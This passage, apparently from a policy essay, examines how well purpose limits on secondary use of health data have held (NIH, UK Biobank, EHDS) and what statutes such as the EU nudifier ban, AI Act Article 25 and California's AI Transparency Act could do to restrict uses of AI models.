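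The regulation leaves technical details to later rules, which the Commission must adopt by 26 March 2027. TEHDAS2, a joint European project preparing for the new system, has published non-binding specifications to inform them. *From regulation to realisation* (Tauscher, Kari and Gersch, 2026) describes a prototype design that gives each permit its own workspace and passes results out through an "airlock". The design worked well for duties that software could turn into a step in the workflow, but the researchers found it difficult to enforce the permit's conditions and to keep a complete record of activity. A system can easily check whether Marsh's name is on the permit, but checking whether an analysis serves the purpose written there takes judgement.

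If a user breaks the rules, the access body can revoke the permit, stop the work and exclude the user from the whole system for up to five years. It must tell the access bodies in other countries, so a banned company could not simply apply there. *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), an entry in the Norwegian EU law tracker Europalov, records that the Commission published draft rules for the shared enforcement tool on 1 September 2026.

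Processing data outside the terms of a permit can bring a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The limit doubles to €20 million or 4% for prohibited uses, extracting personal data, trying to identify people, or ignoring an enforcement measure. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a government agency may face a weaker deterrent than a company that does the same thing.

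None of the rules on secondary use applies to researchers yet. The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* sets out the timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to adopt several key sets of detailed rules |
| March 2029 | Secondary-use rules start to apply to most data, including electronic health records |
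| March 2031 | They extend to the remaining types, including genomic data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join |

A European volunteer in Ruth's position would therefore have her medical record covered from 2029 but her genome only from 2031.

The regulation is much less clear about what happens to AI models after they are trained on the data. Training is an approved purpose, but Article 73, which governs secure environments and downloads, doesn't mention trained models. Suppose a laboratory used the data to train a depression detector like the one in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, and an access body let the laboratory take the model out of the secure environment. An insurer that later bought the model would run it on its own applicants' recordings, not on the records covered by the permit. The ban on insurance decisions applies to data obtained through the system,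 so the insurer could argue it had broken no rule.

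## How well have the limits on secondary use held?

Europe's new permit system for health data will not be tested in practice until 2029, so the evidence so far comes from older arrangements. These rely on the same kinds of consent forms, access committees and contracts that governed Ruth's blood sample, and people have got around each of them.

### Earlier cases

In 1990 members of the Havasupai, a tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon, began giving blood to researchers at Arizona State University. They understood the research was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account of where they came from. The tribe found out in 2003, after a member attended a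 doctoral student's presentation. It sued, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the broad wording on the form covered the later studies.

Fullerton and Lee (2011), in *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, looked at a collection that had caused no such scandal. The Human Genome Diversity Panel holds samples from about 1,000 people in some 50 populations worldwide. Researchers could use it with little oversight because the samples carried no names. Fullerton and Lee searched by keyword and citation and found 148 English-language papers from 2002 to 2009 that had analysed the panel. They read each paper and classified how it had used the panel. The great majority fitted the panel's original purpose, the study of human genetic diversity, but a minority reported findings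 that could be considered objectionable or stigmatising.

Most researchers therefore kept to the purpose, at least in the work they published, even though hardly anyone was checking. Those who didn't may have broken no rule, because research on de-identified samples usually needs no ethics review. Fullerton and Lee concluded that removing names does not protect communities from harm and recommended that a committee review each proposed use.

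Patients can also lose control of their records without having agreed to anything. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, arranged to pass the records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, to test an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law, because it had not told patients enough and they would not have expected this use. The trust signed an undertaking to put things right, the ICO did not fine it, and doctors kept using the app. The ICO made its finding against the trust, which was legally responsible for the records, and not against DeepMind.

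NHS Digital, which then managed England's health data, checked for breaches by auditing organisations that had signed its data-sharing agreements. *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished* (BMJ, 2022) reported that these audits had found hundreds of breaches, including at drug companies and universities, and that NHS Digital had not ended the responsible organisations' access to data.

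### A misleading application

The best-documented failure of an access committee happened at NIH, whose databases would hold Ruth's genome. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, The New York Times, 2026) describes how a group of fringe researchers obtained data from two NIH-funded studies of children's brains and used them in at least 16 papers that claimed to find biological evidence of racial differences in intelligence. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the work as biased and unscientific.

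One of the two studies, the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, covered about 9,500 children. The other, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, scanned, tested and collected DNA from more than 11,000 children. Its promotional material had shown a cartoon child who felt good knowing that scientists were keeping her information safe.

NIH gives such data only to tenure-track professors and senior scientists whose institutions vouch for them, which ruled out most of the group but not Bryan Pesta, a professor of management at Cleveland State University. In April 2018 he applied for the Philadelphia data, saying that he wanted to compare brain size and cognitive ability in men and women. A month earlier John Fuerst, a graduate student in the group, had emailed him that a focus on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data they could also use to study race. Another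 member, the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard, suggested getting further datasets by masking the nature of a study "with usual medical terms". The emails came to light in Pesta's later lawsuit against his university. Pesta denies misleading NIH and defends the research.

NIH approved Pesta's proposed use, which was unobjectionable. Pesta and Fuerst then analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home, where NIH could not see what they did. Pesta also sent the children's genetic data to an unapproved foreign laboratory's tool to predict their skin colour. In August 2019 he, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and a fourth author published a paper that attributed differences in intelligence between people of mixed ancestry largely to genes and did not concern sex differences or brain size.

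Within a month, NIH ordered Pesta to "immediately cease all work" with the Philadelphia data and opened an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still under way, it also approved his request for the ABCD data. It did not answer when The New York Times asked why. In 2021 it accused him of misconduct and suspended his access to its databases for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed.

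The suspension did not recover the data. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed his copies, but could not say whether Fuerst had made one from the computer at his home. The group has kept publishing. A 2024 book by Fuerst and his colleagues mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times, and his co-authors have included a freelance researcher in China and a professor in Russia, neither of them eligible for access. Fuerst is in much the same position as company C, the marketing firm in the invented case about diet-pill advertisements. NIH could suspend Pesta because it had an agreement with him, but his collaborators had no access of their own for it to suspend.

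Cleveland State punished Pesta more severely than NIH could, firing him in 2022. He sued, arguing that he was a victim of cancel culture. A federal judge dismissed the case, finding that the university had fired him "because of his own misconduct" with restricted data, not for the content of his research. An appeals court agreed in November 2025.

Terry Jernigan, who co-directs the ABCD Study, called the misuse "evil" and said it was bad science that advanced an unethical agenda. But the scientists who lead the study decided not to tell the families. Angela Laird, who helps run it in South Florida, said they had struggled with the decision. Many of her participants are Black or Hispanic, and she thought reading the papers would upset them. Hakon Hakonarson, who co-led the Philadelphia study, said his team saw no need to inform parents because the papers did not reveal any child's identity.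 Families who learned of the misuse from The New York Times were dismayed, and some said they would never have taken part if they had known.

Laird's reason is humane, but the decision excluded the volunteers, the only group with a personal stake in the limits. They cannot complain about a breach or leave the study if they do not know about it.

NIH has since introduced an online portal where users must complete training and pass a test on responsible use before they can see the ABCD data. That will help careless researchers, but Pesta would presumably have passed the test. The agency has also relaxed its rule discouraging "stigmatizing research". Within weeks of President Trump taking office in 2025, it revised the guidelines for a large genetic database so that its description of such research no longer mentioned skin colour, ancestry or ethnicity. A study of the kind that Pesta's group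 felt it had to disguise in 2018 might now meet fewer objections there. Like Meta with its military clause, NIH can change the rule without asking the people it protects.

### Why the counts are floors

According to government records that McIntire reviewed, NIH's genomic data were improperly released, used for unapproved purposes or left vulnerable to theft at least 63 times between 2007 and early 2026. NIH responded that it had approved more than 92,000 access requests in that period. That is about one known incident for every 1,460 approvals.

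Neither number is solid enough to support the comparison. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives figures in GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) that imply nearly 37,000 approvals in the 2023 fiscal year alone, so the 92,000 probably leaves something out, perhaps renewals. The number of incidents depends on how hard anyone looked. GAO obtained a list of 40 violations that NIH had confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024:

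| Type of violation | Number |
|---|---|
| No mention of the NIH database in the published paper | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research that broke limits on secondary use, such as a ban on for-profit research | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
| Data that still carried identifiers | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

Of the 40 cases, 30 were more serious than a missing citation, which GAO did not consider a failure of security or data management. Ten of those 30 were plainly about purpose, because somebody did research that the approval or the volunteers' consent did not allow. NIH's committees imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, and often imposed none on researchers who had reported themselves and quickly fixed the problem. This leniency is sensible if NIH wants people to keep reporting, because it learns of violations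 mainly from researchers' own admissions, whistleblowers, and its committees' reading of annual renewal requests and final reports.

GAO's main criticism was that NIH does not actively look for violations. It does not audit whether users encrypt the data or lock the server room, and it investigates only when it has reason to suspect a problem. Institutions that submit data certify their own compliance. NIH officials replied that comprehensive reviews would be difficult with so much research to oversee. GAO accepted that resources were limited, but said NIH could make better use of the yearly reports it already collects and warned that the agency "may be missing violations that go unreported by researchers".

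NIH officials told GAO that none of the 40 violations on the list involved China or the five other countries the United States treats as most threatening to its data. But McIntire learned that in 2024 a researcher in China had obtained the ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. That violation either happened after the list closed or was missing from it. The emails from Pesta's group point to a larger gap, because nothing in NIH's system would have revealed analyses that the group did not publish. Kirkegaard wrote that such analyses would still be useful because they would let the group confirm its beliefs in private.

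The English audits suggest that regulators may find many more breaches by inspecting. NHS Digital's auditors counted hundreds among a limited number of organisations, although a list that long will include many small lapses. NIH's All of Us programme also carries out random audits, and its software flags large data transfers and unauthorised logins from abroad. GAO gives no separate count of breaches for All of Us, so its figures cannot show whether the stricter system works better.

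In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject every new request from the six countries. Researchers there, nearly all of them in China, had made about 7% of requests in the previous fiscal year, and committees had approved around 78% of theirs, the same rate as for everyone else. NIH said judging them one by one took too much work. In effect, it replaced a question about purpose with a question about location. The location question is easier to answer, but it punishes honest Chinese scientists, and the fake affiliation got round it.

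### Half a million people's data on a shopping site

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. It recruited them between 2006 and 2010 for "health-related research in the public interest". On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, probably in China, emailed to say that somebody was selling UK Biobank's data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. A committee set up by the charity's board investigated, and UK Biobank (2026) published the findings in June.

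Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered statistics that anyone could download for free, or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, with names and other direct identifiers removed, and one of those listings advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants. Alibaba took the listings down after the British and Chinese governments became involved, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought data from them.

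UK Biobank's safeguards were supposed to prevent this. Since 2024 it had required nearly all researchers to work on its secure platform, and it had marked its files so that nobody could download them. But researchers need to take their results away to publish them, so the platform let them export files they had made themselves. Nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. The sellers altered the tables slightly and exported them as their own work.

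The committee traced the three listings as far as it could:

- **Second Xiangya Hospital.** A postgraduate who was not registered on the hospital's project used a colleague's login to export the data.
- **Tongji Hospital.** A temporary employee, also unregistered, got in through a registered researcher's account.
- **Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital.** Participant codes in the seller's screenshot matched a project they shared, but the dataset the seller supplied matched a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. Nobody has explained the discrepancy.

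UK Biobank banned all four hospitals, although it may reconsider the last two. The committee warned that its account relied heavily on what the institutions had told it, which it had little chance to verify. A hospital facing a ban has an incentive to blame a junior who was never on the project.

UK Biobank's monitoring had not detected any of the listings, and the independent expert who advised the committee concluded that without the tip-off UK Biobank might never have known about them. Once it had a sample, though, it could identify the project the data came from by matching the sample against its records of what each project had received. A developer of an open-weight model cannot trace a copy this way, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same file.

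At the government's request, the charity closed the platform to everyone on 23 April. It emailed 28,582 researchers, most of whom had nothing to do with the breach, and cut off analyses still running. Some researchers replied that thesis deadlines and funded projects were at risk. Anthropic's vetted customers similarly lost access to Mythos when export controls took it offline because of a weakness in the public version.

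In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, the charity's chief executive promised participants a strict limit on the size of exported files, daily monitoring of all exports and, by about the end of the year, software to detect participants' records in outgoing files. A size limit is crude, but it would stop someone from taking tables on half a million people. The data for sale were tables. Researchers could never download the whole genome sequences, which run to petabytes.

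The software has taken longer than he hoped. The committee's detailed timetable puts its completion between April and June 2027. Until then, people must check exports by hand, which would take more than 80 full-time staff at normal levels of use. UK Biobank's notice to users, *UKB-RAP*, set out a phased reopening from September, with no downloads of results at first. On 22 October Collins announced that an outside security firm had cleared the platform and that the charity was waiting for official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites the university's researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they may now take off the platform.

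The notice to users also contains the charity's most effective new sanction. It will readmit only researchers and institutions that are up to date with their training, annual reports and deletion of old data. An institution that for years ignored reminders to delete its files now has a reason to answer them if it wants to return.

### The copies outside the platform

The reopening terms mention deletion because many researchers already had copies of the data when the platform was introduced. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank sent participants' data to researchers on more than 4,000 projects, under contracts that required them to keep the data secure and delete it at the end. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data. About 700 of them have never confirmed that they deleted it, although their contracts have expired. About 200 others have exemptions that still let them download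 data.

Those copies leak, mostly by accident. Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers trying to comply have uploaded participants' data along with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) describes one such file, which held millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants. The leak became public in March, a month before the Xianyu listings.

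medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* attacks the June report for leaving these exposures out. The group, which campaigns for patient privacy, counts more than 500 and objects that the committee looked only at the Chinese cases. It also points out that the committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day, and that UK Biobank's own lawyer served as its secretary. These are fair criticisms of an inquiry that the charity had promised would be comprehensive. The committee did discuss the accidental postings as a continuing risk, but it did not investigate them one by one.

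Scientists were more positive. One, quoted by the Science Media Centre, called the ban on downloads the most important change because it removed a weakness "that was built on trust". Checking exports should make it much harder to repeat what the sellers did, but it does nothing about files that left years ago, for which UK Biobank still depends on the people who hold them. Its contracts allow it to audit whether institutions have deleted their data, and the committee recommended that it do so, choosing whom to check based on risk.

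Outside oversight was also light. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, an ethics committee gave UK Biobank a general approval in 2021, and the charity decides which researchers get access. That approval was due for review in April 2026, the month of the listings, but the charity had requested and received a six-month extension. In July, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the government expects of organisations that give approved users access to human genomes.

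Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that approval before access is not enough, and that oversight should continue, in proportion to the risk, for as long as anyone holds the data. Technical safeguards such as logs, on this view, also need an institution accountable for downstream use. The Philadelphia case supports this, since NIH checked Pesta most strictly before he had done anything wrong and almost stopped checking once he had the data.

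### What the controls did achieve

Breaches are more likely to make news than compliance, so the reported cases are not a fair sample. The diversity panel comes closest to one, and most published research using it stayed within its limits on use. Nearly all of UK Biobank's projects have had no known breach of purpose, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because there has been so little inspection.

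NIH committees turn some people away, approving about 78% of requests. GAO does not say why the rest fail, but some applicants must be asking for something the volunteers did not agree to. McIntire cites a Guardian report that British authorities denied Kirkegaard and his colleagues access to the country's genetic data because they were "not bona fide researchers". The group claimed to have obtained British data anyway. UK Biobank disputed this in 2024, saying that Kirkegaard had made such claims before while still trying to get access. If UK Biobank is right, Britain's check stopped the same people who got into an American database by finding a professor to apply for them.

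Removing names has protected individuals even when other controls failed. After 14 years of sharing data, UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that participant's help. But a person who recognises a neighbour in a leaked table is unlikely to report it. The committee admitted there was little hard evidence on how great the risk of identification is, and recommended new research that takes account of recent AI models.

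Volunteers have mostly stayed. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 people after the listings, and by 22 May 158 had confirmed they were leaving, about one in 2,700. An earlier report about access for Chinese researchers had led 166 to leave. Many participants complained that they had heard the news from the media first, and the committee found that their tone improved after the charity wrote to them directly. Telling people about a breach may harm a study less than the leaders of the ABCD Study feared, though ABCD's volunteers were children and many were targets of the misuse.

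### How far does the comparison with models hold?

These controls had advantages that model developers mostly lack:

| | Restricted health data | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Named researchers whose institutions sign a contract | Account holders, some of whom the provider checks | Anyone who finds a copy |
| Permitted use | One approved project | Anything not on a list, except for vetted users | Anything not on a list, if there is one |
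| What the holder can see | Publications and reports, plus logs if the work stays on a platform | Requests and answers, unless the provider has agreed not to keep them | Almost nothing |
| What a violator can lose | Data available nowhere else, and sometimes a job | An account | Usually nothing |
| What survives a ban | Any data already copied | The answers already received | The whole model |

The comparison is discouraging for open-weight models. UK Biobank knew every institution that had downloaded its data, had a signed contract with each and could refuse to give them anything more, yet about 700 did not confirm that they had deleted the data. Google's terms for older Gemma models also require users who break the terms to delete every copy, but Google has no list of who holds one. If many universities neglect a promise to delete, such a promise will do little to restrain an anonymous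 downloader.

In another respect the comparison is too harsh on open models, because the two kinds of rule are meant to prevent different things. UK Biobank's limits fail as soon as an outsider has the data, and NIH counts even a missing citation as a violation. Meta wanted outsiders to have Llama and objects only to certain uses, so millions of people can use an open model as they please without breaking any term. A leaked medical record permanently exposes the person it describes, but a copied model puts nobody at risk until somebody misuses it. A developer could therefore lose track of nearly every copy of its model and still see little of the harm its policy is meant to prevent.

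Limits on secondary use are easier to enforce for hosted models than the health cases suggest. Pesta worked at home, and NIH learned what he was doing when he published it. If he had needed to run every analysis on NIH's computers, its staff could have seen a study of sex differences turn into one of skin colour. Anthropic can watch for similar changes in how its vetted penetration testers use its models. A stolen login also does less damage when the model is hosted. The postgraduate at Second Xiangya could copy and keep data on half a million people, but a thief who uses a Mythos account gets answers only until Anthropic closes it.

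Answers can add up, however. The sellers on Xianyu got their tables out by presenting them as results that researchers were allowed to take away. The Chinese developers whom Anthropic accuses of copying Claude also collected outputs they were allowed to have, one answer at a time, and allegedly used them to build models with some of the same abilities. In both cases the holder guarded the database or model itself but had to release its outputs, because nobody would use it otherwise. UK Biobank's planned software can at least look for rows of data about individual people, but no single answer from Claude is forbidden in that way.

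Providers of hosted models could not simply adopt the controls used for health data. UK Biobank cannot easily find the staff to check exports for fewer than 30,000 researchers, and a popular chatbot has many times as many users. Most of those users have not stated a purpose that anyone could compare with what they do. Only arrangements such as Anthropic's verification programmes come close to the health-data controls, because they involve a named applicant, a described use and an organisation that has something to lose. But they share the weakness that Pesta exploited, which is that an applicant with real credentials can describe an innocent project while intending a different one.

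They also lack the main source of leverage. A researcher who wants to study the ABCD children has to get the data from NIH, so a three-year suspension hurts, and so does the threat of exclusion from UK Biobank. A user banned from one model can often switch to another that is nearly as good, as the Chinese army did when it moved from Llama to DeepSeek. Anthropic's leverage over its vetted customers depends on Mythos finding security flaws that other models miss, so it will weaken as competitors catch up.

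It may soon be harder to treat health data and models as separate cases. UK Biobank's committee thought there was a reasonable prospect that somebody could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A researcher who trains such a model on the secure platform would naturally regard it as a result and ask to export it, and whoever checks the export will have to decide whether the weights count as a result or as a copy of the data.

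## Could legislation restrict purposes better than private terms?

A licence binds only the people who accept it, which is why company A, in the invented case about diet-pill advertisements, could do little about the marketing firm C. A statute applies to people whether or not they agree to it. If the law forbids false endorsements, C breaks it no matter which model wrote the advertisement or where C got its copy of the model.

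Lawmakers can use this advantage by forbidding a harmful use directly, requiring developers to put certain terms in their licences, or giving the model a legal purpose that still applies when it passes to a new holder.

### Suing the people who misuse open models

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu directly sued the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of women and girls into fake nudes, without relying on any law written for AI models. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, and some ran on adapted open image models.

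California's unfair competition law lets public lawyers sue a business for conduct that breaks other laws, so Chiu did not have to show that any operator had accepted a model's licence. He cited laws against deepfake pornography and images of child abuse. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had closed or stopped serving California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to leave the business and pay $100,000.

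No developer is known to have achieved as much by enforcing its terms. But the result took most of a year, some sites stayed online, and anyone could still use the open models behind them to start another. A city attorney also has to find the operators, several of whom were outside the United States.

### Europe's ban on nudification

The EU's ban on AI "nudifier" apps targets the tools themselves. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to outrage over Grok, a chatbot that undressed people in photographs although its owner's policy prohibited this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

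*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover harmless editing, such as correcting the colours of a nude photograph, which does not increase what the photograph exposes.

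A general image model has no fixed purpose, so the drafters used different tests for different people. A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses the system, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material. A provider, which puts the system on the market, can break it in two ways. Either making the material is the system's intended purpose, or all of these are true:

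- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works.
- Getting it requires no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people have seen or reported.

The second route does not depend on what any particular user intends. An official can enter the request and check the output, much as AI Forensics did with image-editing tools on Hugging Face. A company in xAI's position also could not defend itself by citing its use policy, because the law requires safeguards that reliably prevent the result.

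The test is harder to apply to open weights. The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats weights alone as a model, which becomes part of a system once somebody adds a component such as a user interface. A hobbyist who builds a web page around an open image model could therefore be the provider, while the model's developer might not be. It is less clear how to classify the add-on files that people train on 20 pictures of an actress. If that training counts as a significant modification, responsibility probably moves to whoever did it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

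The Act also leaves a gap for private users, because it does not count people as deployers when they use a tool for personal, non-professional reasons. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph would mostly have to answer to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce such images and publish them.

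### Fines, app stores and complaints

The ban reaches far more companies than a licence could. It applies to providers outside the EU that sell into it, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification app with an annual turnover of €500,000 would therefore face a fine of at most €35,000. The fine is a serious threat to a company like xAI but a modest one to the small firms that make many of these apps, which would be hurt more by losing their customers.

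Regulators can cut off an app's access to customers through the companies that connect them. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, on the ban's first day the Commission sent requests for information under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading. App stores are often the main way people find these apps. Payment companies had similar power over the image-model site Civitai.

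Victims can also complain to national authorities or the Commission's AI Office, which has set up an online tool for this, or go straight to court. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude had no standing under Stable Diffusion's licence. To complain or sue, she still has to learn that the picture exists and find out which tool made it.

### When a general tool gets a risky job

The rest of the AI Act relies more on purpose. It imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which qualify because of their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

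A chatbot sold for general office work has no high-risk purpose. If a recruitment agency sets it up to rank applicants, the agency changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, the agency then counts as the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, even if it never agreed to anything with the chatbot's maker.

It is sensible to regulate a general-purpose model through duties that begin when someone chooses a regulated use. Nobody has to predict every use when the model is released, and the person who chose the use already knows about it.

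Article 25 can also give a private restriction legal weight. In the Act's 2024 wording, the original provider must give the new one information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer that forbids hiring decisions in its terms could therefore leave the agency with all the duties but without the documents it needs to meet them. That gives a law-abiding agency a strong reason to choose another tool. According to a law firm's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the 2026 amendments put more weight on cooperation between companies in the supply chain and add new duties on written agreements.

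None of this restrains the agency yet. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the duties for high-risk uses, including employment, education and law enforcement, have been postponed to 2 December 2027, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU safety laws to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers wanted technical standards to be ready first. The delay gives an agency more than a year to use a chatbot this way without taking on those duties.

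### Use policies and the open-source exemption

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their own restrictions. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that build on their models, and both must include any acceptable use policy. A bank that builds directly on a model should therefore receive the policy from the developer. But the Act does not specify what a policy must forbid.

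The Act exempts some developers from supplying these documents. Their models must have public weights and a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute them, and must not be powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A licence that withholds permission for some uses does not allow free use. Llama 4's licence clearly does not qualify, because it excludes the largest companies and some European users. It is less clear whether a licence with a single narrow safety clause would qualify.

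The exemption favours developers that don't restrict how their models are used. A university that releases a model under Apache 2.0 avoids the paperwork, but may have to produce it if it adds a list of forbidden uses. This burden is small for Google or Meta and more noticeable for the universities and small organisations that use behavioural-use licences.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the exemption for a different reason. They argue that publishing weights makes uncontrolled reuse more likely, so a law concerned with risk should not relax its rules when weights are published. They cite Mixtral 8x7B, a strong model that the French start-up Mistral released openly in December 2023, soon after lawmakers announced the exemption. The timing is weak evidence, since Mistral had already released an open model that September.

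### California makes developers enforce a term

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, works partly through developers' licences. It applies to companies whose systems generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. These companies must build in hidden markings that identify the content as AI-generated and offer a free tool that detects them. When they license a system to someone else, the contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the markings.

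If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Government lawyers can seek $5,000 from the company for each violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and can seek a court order against the licensee. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

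Suppose company A makes an image model with enough users to fall under the Act. Company B licenses the model, removes the markings and posts the altered copy online, where company C downloads it. Before the Act, A might have ignored this because suing B would have cost more than it recovered. Now A has to respond, and state law requires B to stop, whether or not anyone can own copyright in the weights. C's position is more doubtful because it has no licence from A to revoke.

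The amendment partly closes that gap. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the markings. This duty applies to sites such as Hugging Face, which can remove the copy that C would otherwise find.

The approach has two limits. The 96-hour deadline starts only when the company knows of a breach, so a company that never looks for breaches is unlikely to face it. The rule also conflicts with standard open-source licences. Apache 2.0 gives users an irrevocable right to modify the software, and a developer cannot grant that right and also revoke the licence of anyone who removes the markings. Gemma 4 avoids this conflict because it produces text, which the Act does not cover.

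California's compulsory term does not restrict purposes, since satirists and fraudsters alike must keep the markings. The legislature could also order developers to include a ban on fraud, but a breach would be much harder to prove. A detector can check whether a picture carries a marking, but the picture does not show what its maker wanted it for.

The EU's equivalent rule, in the AI Act, requires providers themselves to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and leaves licences out. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

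### A purpose attached to the model

Mühlhoff, an ethicist, and Ruschemeier, a lawyer, want the law to restrict models in the way data protection restricts personal data. In their example of the depression detector, European data protection law loses its hold in stages:

1. Patients agree to let a hospital research group use their recordings and medical records to improve psychiatric care. The law limits the data to that purpose.
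2. The group makes the recordings anonymous and trains the model in a way that leaves no personal data in its weights. The law stops applying, because it covers only personal data.
3. The group sells the model to a company that screens job applicants. No data protection rule stands in the way of the sale.
4. The company runs the model on an applicant's voice. That is personal data again, so the law returns, but the company can ask the applicant to consent, and an applicant who refuses may lose the job.

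The promise made to the patients does not protect the applicant, because she was never a patient. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that the danger comes from someone having the model, since whoever has it can infer private facts about anyone whose voice they can record. They told the German technology publication heise, in *AI models*, that employers already want such tools.

Under the proposal, people could train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. A matching rule would stop the hospital's anonymous recordings from going to an insurer that wanted to train its own detector. Anyone training a model would have to show where the data came from and why it was collected. The table sets out the main duties.

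| When | What the developer or later user does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | States the model's purpose and shows that it fits the purpose of the data | The supervisory authority can review it |
| Before training | Assesses other uses the model could have, including unintended ones | The developer, at first |
| If the assessment finds a high-risk use | Registers the model, which goes into a public database | A central authority, possibly the EU's AI Office |
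| Before publishing the weights of a registered model | Waits for a decision | The authority, which can require hosted access instead |
| When publishing the weights of any model | Publishes the risk assessment too | Anyone who reads it |
| On any later use, change or transfer | Keeps to the stated purpose | The supervisory authority |

The proposal would work well for the depression detector. The detector's purpose is easy to state, the recruiter's use clearly falls outside it, and the rule binds the recruiter however many companies have owned the model since the hospital sold it. The rule would also apply to a recruiter who hid the detector inside a larger scoring system and never displayed the diagnosis.

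The AI Act does only part of this. It already prohibits systems that infer emotions at work, though a vendor might argue that depression is a medical condition and not an emotion. From December 2027 it will regulate the recruiter's use as high-risk, but it does not regulate the sale. The duties for general-purpose models do not cover the detector either, because the Commission's guidelines exclude models trained only for a narrow task such as transcribing speech (Quinn Emanuel, *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*).

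Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also object that the Act lets providers describe the purpose of their own systems, so a company could claim a harmless one to avoid the stricter rules. They want a public authority to judge a system by its possible uses.

A strict purpose rule would also block some welcome uses. A crisis helpline might want to use the detector to identify callers in danger, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as psychiatric care. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes refer to "compatible" purposes, which would leave room for the helpline. But they criticise the same compatibility test in data protection law, because the organisations that want to reuse the data apply it themselves. They reply to critics who worry about harm to research that patients will volunteer more readily if they can trust that nobody will use the resulting model against other people.

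### A model without a single purpose

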